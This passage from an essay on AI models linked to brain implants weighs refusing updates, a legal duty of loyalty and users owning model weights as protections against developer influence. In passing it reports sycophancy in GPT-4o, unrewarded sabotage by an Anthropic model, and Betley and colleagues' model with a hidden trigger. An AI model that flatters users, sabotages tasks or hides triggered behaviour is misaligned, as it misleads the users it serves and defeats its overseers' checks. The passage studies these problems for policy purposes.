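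Suppose 10,000 people with implants vote on a local measure that 4,800 of them initially support. If their models come from many developers with different slants, the slants may roughly cancel out. If they all use one model, and it persuades 5% of the 5,200 opponents to switch, the measure gains 260 votes and passes by 5,060 to 4,940. The developer has then decided the vote, even though everyone has the same powers, as Musk wants. The 5% is invented, but the assistants in Jakesch and colleagues' study did shift people's opinions.

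Émile Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's plans to merge people with AI, doubts that access would be wide. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), which is mainly about proposals to upload minds to computers, Torres asks who would own the computers and whom the owners would admit. Torres expects billionaires to keep the opportunity to themselves. This prediction about their motives may be wrong, since companies usually earn more by selling to many people. Ownership matters however many people get access, because anyone whose mind ran even partly on a company's machines would depend on that company to keep them running.

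Musk's reply would be stronger if people could choose among many independent models and switch between them without surgery. That would give them some protection against any one developer, though each model would still have to serve its own user.

### Refusing updates, requiring loyalty and owning the model

A right to refuse updates would give users some of the control that the companies now have. With it, people could have kept the GPT-4o of mid-April 2025 and avoided the flattery. But anyone who had accepted the flattering version could have kept it after OpenAI fixed the problem, and many might have, since people in the trial liked it. Refusing updates could also leave security holes open. If Neuralink's first patient had refused the changes that engineers made after his threads pulled out, he would have lost much of his control over the cursor.

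Treating decoder updates and model updates separately would solve part of this. A decoder update is easy to judge, because the user can see whether it gets more words right. To judge a model update, the user could keep a list of 200 decisions they made before the connection and have both versions of the model predict them. If the old version matches 170 and the new one 150, the user has good reason to refuse the update, because two equally good versions would differ by that much only about one time in 80. The test would miss goals that show up only in unfamiliar situations, but it would catch a slant in ordinary decisions.

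Old versions also cost money to run. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for paying customers after many complained. A legal right to keep using an old model would need to specify how long the company must keep it available, and the right would be worthless if the company went bankrupt.

Another proposal is a legal duty of loyalty. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has argued that companies holding people's data should owe those people duties like those of a doctor or lawyer. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed this into a duty of loyalty for privacy law, and in 2020 Anthony Aguirre and colleagues argued for making AI systems loyal to their users. A supplier with this duty would face consequences for setting its own interests against the user's.

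The duty would work best against deliberate slants. If a company gave its grocery agent a bonus of 0.2 for selling one supplier's brand, it would clearly breach the duty, and a court could order it to hand over its training records. The duty would work less well where nobody chose the goal. By its own account, OpenAI added the thumbs-up reward to serve users better, and Anthropic's researchers never rewarded their model for sabotage. A law could require companies to test for such goals and make them liable for harm regardless of intent. This would give companies a strong incentive to align their models, but they would still have to find out how.

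Lina Khan and David Pozen, who are sceptical of Balkin's idea, pointed out in 2019 that company directors also owe duties to shareholders, whose profits may depend on influencing users. Loyalty is also hard to define for someone whose wishes conflict. If a dieter plans on Sunday to avoid cake but asks for one on Friday, a loyal agent might order it or hold him to his plan, and he could sue over either choice.

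Users would take the most control from the companies by owning and running their own models. Developers already publish the weights of some capable models, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run one at home. No company could then rewrite the prompt overnight, push an unwanted update or end the service by going bankrupt. The implant maker would have to let the device connect to a model the user chooses, and a regulator could require this. Other people would be at risk, because no one could recall a dangerous model once its weights were on thousands of private machines.

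Owning a model doesn't change what it learned before the user got it. If someone downloads the grocery agent that gives its supplier a weight of 0.4, the supplier can no longer raise that weight, but the agent will keep choosing the supplier's brand. Testing may also miss some problems. An owner of Betley and colleagues' model with the hidden trigger would have had little chance of finding the trigger phrase, even with access to the model's weights.

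The owner has the weights, so they could retrain the model. They would need examples of good choices or a way to score the agent's choices, and a way to check what it learned. Betley and colleagues' experiment suggests that training the agent on a few thousand grocery orders might also change how it behaves outside shopping. Most people would hire someone to do the work and would have to trust that person's choice of rewards.
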